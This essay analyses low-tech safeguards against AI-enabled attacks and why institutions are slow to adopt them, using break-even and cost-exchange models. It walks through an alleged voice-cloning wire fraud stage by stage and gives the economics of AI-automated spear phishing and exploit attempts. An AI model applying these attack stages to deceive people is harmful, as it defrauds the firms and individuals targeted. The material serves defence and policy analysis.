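# Cheap low-tech safeguards against AI-enabled attacks and why they go unbuilt

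## The safeguards and the step in an attack that each one blocks

An AI-enabled attack is a deliberate harmful act in which people use artificial intelligence (AI) to make the act cheaper, faster, more convincing or possible at all. Examples include cloning an executive's voice to extract a payment and having a language model write the code for hacking into a computer system. A low-tech safeguard is a defence that needs no AI and works by a simple rule, a delay, a second person or a physical barrier. For example, accounts staff phone the boss back before they send a large transfer, a company that makes DNA to order checks what the customer has ordered before making it, and a water utility keeps its pump controls off the internet.

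Nearly all of these safeguards are older than the AI used in the attacks they now have to stop. Companies used call-backs and double signatures when forgeries came by letter and fax. The safeguards have become a topic in AI policy because AI has made imitation and hacking easier more quickly than people have learnt to spot them, and because many institutions still don't adopt simple defences until attacks are frequent.

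### One attack, from preparation to payout

In November 2026 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment that describes a cloned-voice fraud from start to finish. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story, the three defendants are accused of targeting thousands of companies over more than a year and a half and stealing about $129 million. The alleged victims include hospital systems, a Rhode Island bank and a pet food company. No court has tried the allegations. The defendants were arrested in Spain and Britain in June, August and September, and extradition requests were still pending, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026).

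The alleged method began when someone in a company's accounting department got an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential deal. The defendants followed up with a phone or video call, using AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes the face, and told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major law firm. The group also posed as the lawyer and asked for large wire transfers to bank accounts around the world. They then turned the money into cryptocurrency and shared it out.

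*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) splits this kind of fraud into eight stages. It is one practitioner's framework, and Ashraf has so far coded only one incident with it, but the stages make it easier to see where AI helps. The attacker collects recordings and organisation charts (reconnaissance), imitates how the executive writes (persona reconstruction), clones the voice or face (identity synthesis), arranges the order of emails and calls (channel orchestration) and uses authority, urgency and secrecy to apply pressure (trigger activation). AI has made most of this easier. Imitating someone used to take talent and a lot of time per victim, but software can now do it for any executive who has spoken on a public recording. People still did some of the acting in the indicted case, where one defendant allegedly played British lawyers from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call".

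Victims can't be relied on to tell a cloned voice from a real one. Ashraf cites a meta-analysis in which people told deepfakes from real media about 55.5% of the time, slightly better than guessing. *SENTRY* (2026), which describes a detector for cloned voices on live calls, gives a higher figure from one study, in which listeners correctly identified AI-generated callers about 70% of the time. If accounts clerks do as well, they will still miss about 30% of cloned callers. People in that study who often used AI tools did no better than people who never had.

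The attacker's costs have fallen least in the last three stages. In the first, which Ashraf calls "decision compression," the attacker must leave the victim no time and no free channel to check the story until the money moves. The second, compliance extraction, is the payment itself, which needs somebody with authority over the company's account. In the third, post-attack leverage, the attacker must get the money out of reach; this stage also covers going back to the same victim for more. The wire has to land in a bank account held in some name, and the money has to leave again before anyone recalls it. AI can help forge the papers that open such an account, but the account must still exist, and the bank can freeze it.

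### What the safeguards have in common

Each low-tech safeguard blocks a step that attackers must still complete even with better text, voices or code. That step usually requires controlling a second channel, waiting, or having a physical object.

Out-of-band verification means confirming a request through a separate channel that the requester did not supply. The most common form is the call-back, in which the clerk hangs up and phones the supposed requester on a number already on file. To beat it, an attacker with a perfect clone must also take over the real executive's phone line, or hope that nobody picks up. The indicted scheme shows why the number has to be on file already. An employee who phoned the "lawyer" had spoken to a second person through a second channel and may well have felt that this counted as checking, but the swindlers had supplied that channel too.

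A second approver is another employee who must release a payment independently of whoever entered it. That independence is hard to achieve. In a January 2024 case in Hong Kong that Ashraf coded, a finance worker sent about HK$200 million after a video conference in which all the other participants were fakes. A second approver on that call would have seen the same familiar faces and might also have been fooled.

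Some safeguards slow an attack down. A payment delay holds a transfer for hours or days before it becomes irreversible, which gives the victim a chance to talk to somebody. A rate limit caps how many requests, attempts or payments one party may make in a given time. An AI agent can generate a million password guesses, but if the login page accepts only ten an hour, the agent can't use the rest.

In a payee-name check, the payer's bank compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account and warns of a mismatch before the money leaves. A hardware login key is a small device, often a USB stick, that stores a secret and responds only to the genuine website, so even a perfect copy of a login page that collects the password gets nothing usable from the key. An in-person check requires someone to turn up, usually with identity papers, before they get an account, a credential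 or access to a building.

Synthesis screening means checking what DNA or RNA a customer orders, and who the customer is, before making it. An air gap means that a critical system is not connected to any other network. Manual fallback means that staff can keep a service going by hand, with valves or paper records, while the computers are down. It takes away much of what an attacker gains by getting in, though it does not keep the attacker out.

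Several writers on AI risk have reached the same principle by looking at biological attacks. *Small models, big threats* (2026) recommends that officials work out which raw materials and datasets an AI attack would need and build safeguards around those. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points to the physical supply chain and to a requirement in the US government's AI Action Plan that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA and RNA from providers with robust screening. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as a normal technology, arguing that whatever works against bioterrorism now, such as restricting dangerous materials and equipment, will also work against bioterrorists who have AI.

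The principle holds more fully for some safeguards than for others. Rate limits and payee-name checks are software, and AI is now good at finding software flaws. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), new models have raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1000%. Physical disconnection has no such flaws. Call-backs fall in between, because an AI that persuades a phone company's staff to move a number to a new SIM card also controls the second channel. Ashraf predicts that as call-backs spread, attackers will start to intercept them and answer in a cloned voice. The prediction is untested but reasonable.

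### The catalogue

| Safeguard | Step it blocks | Who pays | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back | Keeping the victim on channels the attacker controls | The paying firm, in staff minutes per request | Staff skip it for a senior or urgent request, or dial a number from the message itself |
| Second approver | Getting money out through one deceived person | The paying firm, in staff time and slower payments | The approver signs without looking, or has heard the same false story |
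| Payment delay | Moving the money on before the victim notices | Honest payers, who wait, and the bank that hears their complaints | Exemptions for urgent payments; a victim who still believes the story when the delay ends |
| Payee-name check | Collecting money in an account under another name | Banks, which must build a way to compare names | The payer clicks past the warning, or the attacker has explained the mismatch in advance |
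| Hardware login key | Reusing a stolen password or one-time code | The employer or service, for devices and replacements | The service still accepts a weaker login, or the help desk resets the account for a plausible caller |
| Rate limit | Trying very many times | The service operator and a few heavy legitimate users | The attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts or addresses |
| Synthesis screening | Getting the physical DNA or RNA | The manufacturer, and customers whose orders wait | The order goes to a manufacturer that does not screen |
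| Air gap | Reaching the machine from outside | The operator, who loses remote monitoring and repair | Somebody carries in an infected USB stick, or adds a connection for convenience |
| Manual fallback | Turning a computer failure into a loss of service | The operator, in training, drills and spare staff | Skills and paper procedures lapse between emergencies |
| In-person check | Passing as someone else from a distance | Both sides, in travel and time | Exceptions for remote staff and customers; forged papers |

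Attackers rarely have to defeat these safeguards directly. In most rows, the safeguard fails because somebody made an exception for speed or politeness, which is what a swindler posing as an impatient chief executive asks for. AI also makes attacks cheaper to launch. This worsens the defender's cost-exchange ratio (the defender's cost of stopping an attack divided by the attacker's cost of launching it), at least for safeguards that use staff time on every attempt.

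### Adaptation: avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual framework for defences of this kind. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how far it has spread. It contrasts this with "capability-modifying" measures, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or limiting who may use it. How far governments should restrict models is a separate dispute, and Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restriction.

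Their case rests partly on falling prices. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, some 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Small teams can also cheaply strip the safeguards from any model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) they can download, and users can talk their way around many of the others. They also argue that restrictions hinder legitimate users, since a model that refuses to discuss virology frustrates students and doctors as well as would-be terrorists.

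Bernardi and colleagues lay out a chain with five links. Somebody develops a capability, it diffuses, somebody uses it harmfully, an initial harm follows, and the initial harm leads to a wider impact. Adaptation can intervene before each of the last three links:

- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or costlier in the first place, either by keeping a needed resource from the attacker or by a credible threat of punishment. Synthesis screening belongs here.
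- **Defence** accepts that the harmful use happens and lowers the chance that it succeeds. Call-backs, second approvers, hardware keys and payee-name checks belong here. Bernardi and colleagues' own example is a company facing targeted phishing emails that lets only a few employees see sensitive files, and then only with colleagues' approval.
- **Remedy** accepts the initial harm and limits what follows from it. Manual fallback is one remedy, and fast recovery of stolen money is another.

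An air gap could count as avoidance or defence, depending on how one defines the use. The choice matters little, because the framework still helps people notice missing safeguards. A firm with good phishing training but no way to recall a payment, for example, relies entirely on defence. Bernardi and colleagues expressly make no claim about the merits of the measures they give as examples.

Road safety is the precedent they like best. In a companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving reduced deaths, even though cars got no slower. The comparison is encouraging, but deaths had risen for decades before the safeguards arrived.

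In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) sort much the same measures by whether they help to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it, or adapt afterwards (a narrower sense of "adapt" than Bernardi's). They put synthesis screening and multi-factor login under "resist", splitting a network into segments under "absorb", and restoring from air-gapped backups under "recover". They acknowledge that there is little concrete evidence on how well such measures work in an AI context, and that their examples come from risks that did not involve AI.

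### AI defences or simple ones

A rival view is that AI attacks need AI defences. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, calls for a "digital immune system" of models that learn what normal activity looks like and then flag or halt whatever departs from it. Banks already catch fraudulent card payments this way within milliseconds, and email providers catch phishing. Nouri would extend the method to power grids, where a model could notice odd voltage flows before equipment breaks, and to DNA synthesis, where it could compare every order with a database of pathogen fragments. The volume of activity is a good argument for automated checks, since no bank can phone cardholders about every purchase.

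Voice fraud is a harder case for this school. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) ranks voice-clone scam calls as the fastest-growing kind of deepfake harm by reported loss and makes real-time detection on phone lines a research priority. The main obstacle it lists is that phone networks compress the sound, which blurs the traces that detectors look for. *SENTRY* describes one attempt at such a detector, which gives a verdict in the first seconds of a call. It reports that earlier systems cope badly with new voice generators and that their performance fell by up to a factor of ten on real-world recordings. Unlike a call-back, a detector therefore needs updating whenever the generators improve. But a detector in the phone network would cover people who never think of calling back, which is most people.

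Reviewers of this field tend to favor combining detection software with procedural checks. In *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), detection software filters out obvious fakes and complements out-of-band checks. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a literature survey, attributes resilience against impersonation fraud to procedures combined with technical measures, and finds no single detection tool sufficient.

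MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argued in *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026) that fast automated attacks are decades old and that defending against them doesn't require AI. The argument centres on "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. The security firm CrowdStrike put the 2025 average at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. If a company takes 30 minutes after an alarm to lock accounts and isolate machines, it will be too late to stop the average intruder from spreading, even if an AI raises the alarm within a millisecond. MalwareTech prefers safeguards that make what an intruder steals useless or put it out of reach: storing passwords in a protected enclave, using a different administrator password on every machine, separating parts of the network, and applying a fixed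 rule that isolates a machine at the first sign of password theft. A laptop isolated by mistake can be back online in minutes.

Other parts of the essay are out of date, or will be. MalwareTech argues that AI intruders aren't worth the money, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model took over a deliberately weak and undefended test network in only 3 of 10 attempts, at roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success. But the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the test, found that the success rate was still rising as it let the model work longer, and Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5 by the summer. The case for walls and protected passwords doesn't depend on those prices, and it gets stronger if AI intruders turn out to be good.

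Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, from June 2026, quotes security experts who mostly recommend basic measures. Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC names strict rules on data access, identity management and prompt repair of known flaws. But low-tech safeguards such as phone calls and waiting periods cannot find flaws in code, and the article also supports using AI for that. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, advises companies to hunt for bugs in their own systems with cheaper AI models, and the AI security company Aisle found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in the widely used software Curl.

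Much of the disagreement can be resolved by looking at what the defender has to do. A simple rule works well, and keeps working as AI improves, where every attack must pass through one narrow step that can wait for a person or depends on a physical thing. Large payments, DNA shipments and pump controls all have such a step. Simple rules are too slow or too crude where the defender must sort millions of events in seconds or search a large amount of code. Nouri's own example of DNA orders fits both cases, since a model may do the comparing, but the manufacturer stops the attacker by declining to ship.

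### Small crimes every day, catastrophes almost never

*When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who took a call that seemed to come from an acquaintance, about a relative in hospital. Within an hour he had sent 95,990 rupees, and only then did he contact the real acquaintance, who had never called. His loss was close to the 2025 average for Indian cyber-fraud of about 80,000 rupees per complaint, based on the government's count of 2.8 million complaints and 225 billion rupees in losses. The government doesn't count voice-cloning cases separately. Seth advises hanging up and calling back on a number already saved in the phone. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion suggests that families agree on a safe word beforehand, which is a sort of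 out-of-band check with the second channel set up in advance.

Banks and firms can measure whether a safeguard works when the crime is this common. Call-backs, second approvers, payment delays, payee-name checks, hardware keys and rate limits all produce records, so a bank that changes its rules in March can check by June whether its losses have fallen. A delay that stops only half of such frauds is still a success. But a pet food company may face an AI impersonation of its chief executive only once, while its bank sees such cases among its customers regularly. The firm that must make the call-back therefore has the least experience of why it matters.

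Synthesis screening, air gaps and manual fallback exist mainly for events that most of the organizations using them will never face, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack that shuts down a city's water. There are almost no records of such events, and a year without one is very weak evidence that the safeguard works. These safeguards must also meet a higher standard, because a customer turned away by one DNA manufacturer can try the next, and a single delivery may be enough for such an attack.

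## Cost models: what an attack costs and what blocking it costs

In 1985 the Reagan administration was researching the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. Opponents argued that the Soviet Union could add missiles for less than the United States would spend on stopping them. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, responded to that concern by requiring that a missile defence be "cost effective at the margin", which Time explained as meaning that adding defences must be cheaper than adding offensive weapons. Otherwise, Nitze expected the defence to encourage the other side to build more missiles, according to *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022). He also required that the defence work and that it survive an attack on itself. According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, he promised that the administration would not deploy technologies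 that failed these tests.

The cost-exchange ratio, the defender's cost divided by the attacker's, expresses the same idea as a number. When it is below 1, the defender can keep going at less expense than the attacker. The term was already in use in 1985, when the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that newer technology had removed the ratio as a reason to oppose the programme. "At the margin" means comparing the cost of one more interceptor with the cost of one more missile, ignoring money already spent on radars and research.

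### Drones, interceptors and shelters

Drone warfare gives the clearest current figures. The Mitchell Institute (2026), a US think tank on air power, estimates that a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone, costs about $35,000. A Patriot PAC-3 interceptor costs about $3.7 million, roughly 106 times as much. A guided rocket fired from a fighter jet costs about $25,000, or 0.7 times as much as the Shahed, and Ukraine's interceptor drones cost $1,000 to $2,500 each, less than a tenth as much. These comparisons assume that every shot hits and leave out the cost of the jet. The US Navy's spending in the Red Sea includes more of the real costs. The Navy spent over a billion dollars to stop an estimated 480 Houthi missiles and drones, or more than $2 million each.

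A bad cost ratio hurts most in a long campaign. During the 2026 war with Iran, Gulf states fired hundreds of Patriot interceptors at Shaheds, according to Bruegel's *The costs and failures of air defence in the Iran conflict* (2026). The US government has contracted for production of PAC-3 interceptors to rise from about 600 a year to 2,000, while one estimate cited by the Mitchell Institute puts Iran's Shahed output at 10,000 a month. Nets avoid this problem because a net costs the same whether it stops one drone or ten. Ukraine uses them widely, and the Mitchell Institute recommends them for air bases as a cheap barrier that barely interferes with flying.

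Robert Greenway, a former National Security Council official, objected to the whole calculation in an opinion piece for The Washington Times (2026). He argued that an interceptor's price should be compared with the value of what it protects, and cited Tower 22 in Jordan, where a single drone killed three American soldiers in 2024. Costlow makes a similar point about aircraft carriers, which the United States buys even though the latest cost about $13 billion and an enemy could presumably sink it with something far cheaper. Both are right that a poor cost ratio is no reason to leave soldiers undefended. But the military can still run out of interceptors, and Greenway accepts that it needs cheaper ones.

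Defenders therefore need two calculations. The cost-exchange ratio shows which side can afford to continue. Comparing a safeguard's cost with the loss it prevents shows whether to buy it. The attacker's costs matter to that second calculation only because they affect how often attacks come. *Concrete Sky*, by Walton and Shugart, gives an example of the second. The Pentagon planned to go without hardened shelters, at about $30 million each, for new B-21 bombers that cost over $600 million each. On money alone, a shelter pays for itself if it cuts the chance of losing the bomber on the ground by five percentage points over its lifetime. Walton and Shugart called the plan foolish. In April 2026, with US bases in the Middle East under Iranian attack, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was asking for "more and more bunkers", according to Air Force Times' *Calls for tougher US bunkers, hangars go back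 years, analysts say* (2026).

### A check on every payment

Air defence crews fire an interceptor only when they see a target, but a clerk who phones back to confirm payment requests must check the honest ones too, because the clerk can't tell which are fraudulent. The cost of these calls per attack therefore depends mostly on how many attacks arrive.

If a firm makes 1,000 call-backs a year, and each takes ten minutes of staff time at $45 an hour, the call-backs cost $7.50 each and $7,500 a year. That total is the same however many fraudsters try the firm, so the cost per attack is $7,500 if one tries that year and $75 if a hundred do.

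Suppose each attempt costs the fraudster $100. The cost-exchange ratio is then 75 with one attempt and 0.75 with a hundred. For any check on all traffic, the ratio is the firm's yearly bill for checking divided by what attackers spent on that firm. If AI cuts the cost of each attempt to a tenth and attackers make ten times as many as a result, the ratio stays the same, although the firm is in much more danger. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether a firm should call back.

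The break-even attack rate is a better one. It is the yearly chance of attack above which a safeguard saves its owner more than it costs, and the formula is short:

break-even rate = yearly cost of the safeguard ÷ (loss per successful attack × share of attacks stopped)

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives losses from business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier, usually by email, to divert a payment. Victims filed 24,768 complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $3.05 billion, about $123,000 per complaint. If a call-back stops 80% of attempts that would otherwise succeed, it saves the firm an average of $98,400 per such attempt. The break-even rate is then $7,500 ÷ $98,400, or 7.6% a year, which is about one such attempt every 13 years.

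| Yearly chance of an attack | Average loss avoided per year | Cost of call-backs | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $984 | $7,500 | −$6,516 |
| 5% | $4,920 | $7,500 | −$2,580 |
| 7.6% | about $7,500 | $7,500 | about 0 |
| 10% | $9,840 | $7,500 | +$2,340 |
| 50% | $49,200 | $7,500 | +$41,700 |

The phone, the clerk and the success rate are the same in every row. Only the attack frequency changes, and the call-back goes from losing money to saving it as attacks become more frequent. A firm that skipped it in a year with few attacks and adopted it in a year with many may have been right both times.

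Few firms know which row they are in. The United States has several million employers, so the FBI's annual count comes to well under 1% of them. Many victims never report, and firms that make many large payments surely attract more than their share of attacks. But a manager who judges by the average will conclude that the firm belongs in the top row.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed loss. A few enormous frauds raise the average, so the typical loss is probably well below $123,000. But one Hong Kong company lost about $26 million when a finance worker paid out after a faked video conference. For a firm that could lose that much in a single fraud, the same $7,500 of call-backs breaks even if the chance of an attack is about 0.04% a year, or one attack in roughly 2,700 years. A smaller firm might also sensibly pay more than the average loss would justify if a single fraud could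 bankrupt it, just as people do for fire insurance.

Firms can also lower the break-even rate by checking fewer requests. A fraudulent request usually names a new payee or changes a known payee's bank details. If only 100 of the 1,000 requests do either and the clerk calls back only on those, the cost falls to $750 and the break-even rate to about 0.8%. This works only if the rule has no loophole, but I think the most useful result of the calculation is that a narrow check with no exceptions can pay for itself at attack rates where a broad one would lose money.

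### Delay, false alarms and inconvenience

Call-backs cost more than staff time, because they can also delay payments. The lost interest is small, about $14 on $100,000 held for one day at 5% a year. The larger cost is the disruption, such as a property sale that falls through or a supplier who stops shipping. If 50 of the 1,000 call-backs go unanswered and each resulting delay costs the firm $100, the yearly bill rises to $12,500 and the break-even rate to 12.7%.

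False alarms add to the cost when a firm checks only the requests that look suspicious. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent and a filter wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, staff face about ten false alarms for every real fraud. Each alarm takes time, and after a few dozen harmless ones staff may stop checking carefully. If this cuts the share of attacks stopped from 80% to 40%, the break-even rate doubles to about 15%.

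AI defences have similar hidden costs. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) presents a cost model for language models used by security operations teams, which sort through a company's security alerts. It includes the time staff spend checking the models' output, and most set-ups lose money at current prices. Whether a set-up makes money depends mainly on how much the model can do unsupervised, provided staff can trust its answers.

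### Who pays, and when

Each call-back adds a cost to a transaction, so the total rises with the number of legitimate transactions and barely changes with the number of attacks, unless fraudsters send enough requests to make up a large share of the traffic. Call-backs suit firms that make a few large payments but would be impractical for a shop that takes thousands of small ones.

An air gap has a fixed cost, which stays the same however many people try to break in. The operator of a water plant, for example, must send an engineer by car to do work that someone could otherwise do from a desk. Aircraft shelters also have a fixed cost. The drawback is that the operator pays the full amount even in years without attacks, when it sees no benefit.

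A rate limit puts most of the burden on the attacker. At ten guesses an hour, trying a million passwords takes more than 11 years, while an honest user who mistypes twice is unaffected. An attacker who controls 1,000 addresses, each with its own allowance, needs only about four days. The limit is therefore worth roughly what it costs the attacker to get another address or account.

### What AI does to the attacker's bill

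The most detailed cost model of AI-written fraud comes from Fred Heiding and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Spear phishing means sending a deceptive email tailored to one person. In a test on 101 volunteers, about 12% of recipients clicked the link in ordinary phishing emails, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had edited. Researching a target and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the AI system did both for about four cents.

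Their model then compares what a fraudster would earn from phishing with the wage from an ordinary job. Expected income per email is the chance of a click, times the chance that a click leads to money, times the payoff, which they set at $136. They subtract the cost of sending and the fraudster's time, valued at local wages. At Russian wages, and with a 2.35% chance that a click leads to money, expert phishing by hand earns $2 an hour less than an ordinary job, while automated phishing earns about $95 an hour more.

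The labour to build the system costs an estimated $16,120, so automated phishing breaks even at about 10,200 targets, or at 2,900 if clicks make money more often and 54,000 if they rarely do. Several inputs are weak. The chance that a click makes money is based on legitimate marketing. The model also leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, so every method looks more profitable than it is.

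The model also includes a rate limit. Spam filters start blocking a web domain after about 100 emails, and a new domain costs about a dollar, so the limit adds one cent to the cost of each email. On the same middle assumptions, an automated email brings in about $1.72. Even if filters blocked each domain after a single email, the fraudster would still make a profit of about 59 cents per email. The rate limit is therefore too weak to make this fraud unprofitable, though it may still slow it down.

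Later estimates mostly concern single steps of an attack:

- *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating one personalised email at $0.002 to $0.004, and below one cent even with the most expensive model tested. This covers the writing, while Heiding's four cents also paid for research on the target.
- In *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), language models mapped the possible routes of an attack for $0.05 to $0.64 per exercise. Human experts at $45 an hour would have cost $22.50 to $67.50, between 62 and 450 times as much.
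- *CyberChainBench* (2026) tested AI agents on real flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. An attempt at an exploit cost $0.37 with DeepSeek V4, which scored 36.6%, and $14.92 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 20.2%. Paying more did not reliably buy a better attack.

*AI-Enhanced Social Engineering Will Reshape the Cyber Threat Landscape* (O'Neill and Heiding, 2025) estimates that AI could cut the cost of spear phishing by up to 99% at scale. Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI phishing emails had a 54% click rate, 4.5 times the usual rate, and SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* repeated the claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Microsoft's click rates match those from Heiding's 101 volunteers, so the three sources probably count as one piece of evidence.

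None of this gives the cost of a complete fraud. The gang in the November 2026 indictment allegedly needed bank accounts to receive the wires and people to pose as lawyers, and cheaper emails don't remove those costs. Taking over a whole company network is also much more work than writing a message, and it cost thousands of dollars per success in the UK's test of Mythos Preview.

Cheaper attack steps can still change who gets attacked. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many poorly defended firms have been safe because skilled criminals were scarce and had better targets. If an attack takes $500 of labour and a small firm would yield $200 on average, the firm isn't worth attacking. If AI cuts the labour to $50, it is, and the firm may move from the 1% row of the table to the 10% row without changing anything itself.

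AI lowers defenders' costs too. Heiding and colleagues also had language models judge emails, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught about 97% of the phishing with no false alarms, although some other models flagged many legitimate emails. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that AI also lowers the cost of reading unfamiliar code, reproducing a software flaw and drafting a repair, all of which defenders can use directly.

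### When both sides can do more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, rejected the idea that the cost ratio between attack and defence stays fixed as both sides increase their effort. If $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defence, it does not follow that $6 million just beats $2 million. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can walk round it, so extending it along the whole border far more than doubles its value.

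Their model of software flaws makes the point with simple arithmetic. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. The expected number of usable flaws, for A and D up to N, is:

A × (N − D) ÷ N

Suppose a system has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each find the same number. If each finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws, meaning flaws the defender missed. That number rises to 1.6 when each finds two and peaks at 2.5 when each finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. Increasing effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they also found it in a model of ground invasions.

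The pattern appears whenever four conditions hold. A defender who fully covers a point must nearly always win there. A defender with enough money must be able to fully cover every point. Until every point is fully covered, some must be covered thinly enough for the attacker to exploit. The whole attack must fail if it fails at every point.

Missile defence probably breaks the second condition, because interceptors get in each other's way long before they are packed densely enough to block every missile. If the defender fires two interceptors at each missile and each has an 80% chance of hitting, 4% of missiles get through on average, so doubling both arsenals doubles the damage. An average of 0.4 missiles get through when the enemy fires ten, and 40 when it fires a thousand.

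The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, and that defenders fix flaws as soon as they find them. The first and third assumptions make defense look easier than it is, since companies release new code constantly and often fix flaws slowly. The second may make defense look harder than it is. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap helps the defender.

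Murphy and Stone add that only firms that spend more reach the later, defensive phase, and many firms don't spend more. Andrew Lohn, in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), doubts that asking which side the balance favours is useful, since "balance" can refer to the damage done, the difficulty of attacking or the incentive to attack, and the goal is to help defenders in any case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

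Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and pathogens to future work, but their conditions can be applied to call-backs. The second condition, that the defender can cover every route of attack, holds because a firm has a limited number of ways to send money out. The first, that the defence nearly always stops an attempt, fails for a call-back that stops only 80% of them, as it does for missile defence. With ten independent attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, so the firm should expect to be robbed in most years. The call-back is still an excellent purchase, because for $7,500 it cuts the expected yearly loss from $1.23 million to $246,000.

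Adding a second approver who independently stops 80% of the remaining attempts lowers the chance of at least one success to about 34% and the expected loss to about $49,000. If the approver has heard the same false story as the clerk, adding them hardly improves either figure.

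## Economic theories of why institutions wait

On the figures above, call-backs save a firm nearly a million dollars a year if fraudsters target it ten times a year, but lose it money if they target it once a century. A firm without call-backs may therefore have judged its risk correctly. It may also be leaving others to bear the loss, or the government that should have set a rule may be unable to organise itself to do so. What would lead firms to adopt call-backs depends on which explanation applies.

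### Waiting because attacks are rare

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect something an attacker wants, such as a customer list. The firm chooses its spending, z, to make this amount as large as possible:

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Here v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no protection, and S(z, v) is the chance that it succeeds after the firm has spent z. L is the chance of an attack multiplied by the loss from a successful one. Each extra dollar reduces the chance of success by less than the one before, so the firm should stop when the next dollar would avoid less than a dollar of expected loss. If even the first dollar would avoid less than that, the firm should spend nothing.

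Suppose a firm would lose $4 million in a successful attack, and half of all attacks would succeed. In one formula that Gordon and Loeb study, with the values they use for illustration, the first $100,000 of spending cuts the attacker's chance of success from one half to one quarter, and the second $100,000 cuts it to one sixth.

| Yearly chance of attack | Expected loss with no added protection | Best spending | Share of expected loss |
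|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 10% | $200,000 | about $41,400 | 21% |
| 20% | $400,000 | $100,000 | 25% |
| 40% | $800,000 | about $182,800 | 23% |

In the top row, the firm expects to lose $100,000 a year but is still right to spend nothing more on protection, because the first dollar only just pays for itself. Under Gordon and Loeb's second formula, very exposed firms should spend nothing either, since ordinary sums hardly reduce their risk. With L at $400,000, protection pays only if between about 10% and 70% of attacks would succeed without it. Their example of information too exposed to be worth protecting is the news that a company is selling one of its divisions, which too many people could leak.

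For both formulas, the best spending never exceeds about 37% (1/e) of the expected loss and is often much less. Gordon and Loeb left open whether that limit held more widely, and it doesn't. Kjell Hausken found exceptions by changing their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found cases within their assumptions where the best spending comes close to 50%. After relaxing one technical condition about how smoothly the risk falls, Willemson found cases where it comes close to 100%. These examples assume threats that enough money can remove altogether.

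The 37% limit also fits call-backs poorly, because a firm usually adopts the whole rule or none of it. A rule that stops 80% of frauds is worth adopting if it costs up to 80% of the expected loss, so a manager who rejected call-backs because they cost half the expected loss would be misusing the model. The model also leaves out catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, so it doesn't justify delay by a water utility or a DNA manufacturer.

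The firm must estimate its own chance of attack. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley 2016) explains why that chance is low for most people. If there were two million cybercriminals, the internet's two billion users would outnumber them a thousand to one. Criminals who want money must find a victim, break in and turn what they steal into cash, all for less than they expect to earn. Spam and computer worms spread the cost over millions of victims, but most kinds of attack take some effort per victim, so criminals must choose whom to target.

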